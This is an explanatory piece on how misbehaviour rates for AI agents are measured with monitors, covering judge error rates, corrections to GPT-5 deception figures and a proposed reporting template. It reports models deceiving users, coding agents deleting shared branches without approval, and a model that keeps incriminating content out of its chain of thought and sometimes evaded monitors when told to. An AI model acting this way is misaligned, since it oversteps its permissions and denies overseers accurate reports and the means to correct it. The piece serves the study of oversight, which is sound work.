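OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build agents on its models, describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions, such as destructive changes, and can stop the conversation. According to the guide, a flag means only that someone should review what the agent did. The monitor can flag legitimate work and miss real problems, and its alerts are not a complete record.

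According to the guide, OpenAI monitors requests sent through its Responses interface but not through Chat Completions. A company should therefore divide its alerts by the number of monitored sessions, not all sessions. Otherwise, if it went from sending 40% of its agent's sessions through Responses to sending all of them, its alert rate would rise to about 2.5 times the old one even if the agent behaved exactly as before.

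Published rates seldom come with the judge's error rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) comes close. OpenAI ran a monitor on the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, in a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged deception in about 2.1% of responses from gpt-5-thinking and 4.8% of responses from an earlier model, o3. On a separate internal dataset, its precision (the share of flags that are correct) was 81% and its TPR was 84%. If both figures also hold in real use, gpt-5-thinking's true rate is

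2.1% × 0.81 / 0.84 = 2.0%,

and o3's is 4.6%.

The weak point is the precision, which depends on how common deception is in the data. For it to be 81% for both models, the monitor would have to wrongly flag 0.96% of o3's honest responses but only 0.41% of gpt-5-thinking's. A single FPR for both models is a more natural assumption, but OpenAI does not publish one, or the share of deceptive conversations in the dataset, which would allow readers to calculate it. The corrected rates depend heavily on the value:

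| Assumed FPR | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| 0.4% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 3.4% | 0.1% |

The false positive rate can't be much above 2.1%, or the monitor would have flagged more of gpt-5-thinking's responses than it did. The true rate for gpt-5-thinking could therefore be anywhere from zero to 2.5%. But in every row the newer model deceives less often, by a factor at least as large as the ratio of the flag rates. OpenAI's claim that deception fell is better supported than either of the rates, unless the monitor makes quite different errors on the two models.

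Williams and colleagues publish rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, with dates and sample sizes. These are flag rates, so even a tiny false positive rate would matter for the rarest kinds. For example, they report unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 turns. A judge that wrongly flagged one turn in 27,000 would produce that figure even if there were no real cases. Forecasts made before release can also be quite inaccurate. OpenAI estimated in the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which implies 46.6 violations per 100,000. Williams and colleagues later measured 63.4 per 100,000 in real use.

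OpenAI reports a rate of 0.01% for severity 3 misbehaviour by its internal coding agents, based on GPT-5.5 continuing old sessions in a simulated environment. The monitor had a TPR of 97.6% on 21 real transcripts of that severity, each classified ten times, and 69% on 63 borderline transcripts. Repeated classification doesn't increase the number of transcripts, and even a perfect score on 21 would be compatible with a TPR of 87%. OpenAI does not give an FPR, and one false flag in 10,000 would explain the whole 0.01%.

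A TPR measured on one model may not apply to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

The same document reports that, in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Ignoring false flags, the count would halve if Astra misbehaved half as often or if the monitor caught half as large a share of its misbehaviour. The evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade, and Astra also did better on other alignment tests, so some of the improvement is probably real. Finding out how much would require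 measuring the monitor's TPR on Astra's own violations. Reviewers should identify those violations from what the model did, such as the branches it deleted, because reviewers who relied on its reasoning would miss the same cases as the monitor.

### What to report

With the four counts behind its precision and TPR, OpenAI would have let readers calculate an FPR for the GPT-5 monitor. A full report on the coding agent could look like this:

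| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | One session, which counts as a violation if the agent deletes any branch on the shared server without approval |
| Denominator | All 10,000 sessions in the week, including crashed and abandoned ones; 1,000 involved a clean-up request |
| Sampling | Judge A labelled every session; the calibration sessions came from the previous month |
| Judge | Model version, prompt version, parsing rule and date of the last rerun on old sessions |
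| Flag rate | 288 of 10,000, or 2.88% |
| TPR | 90 of 100, or 90% (95% interval 82.6% to 94.5%) |
| FPR | 20 of 1,000, or 2.0% (95% interval 1.3% to 3.1%) |
| Corrected violation rate | 1.0% (95% interval 0% to 2.0%) |
| Stopping rule | One analysis, on a date fixed in advance |

A reader who doubts one of these figures can replace it and redo the calculation.
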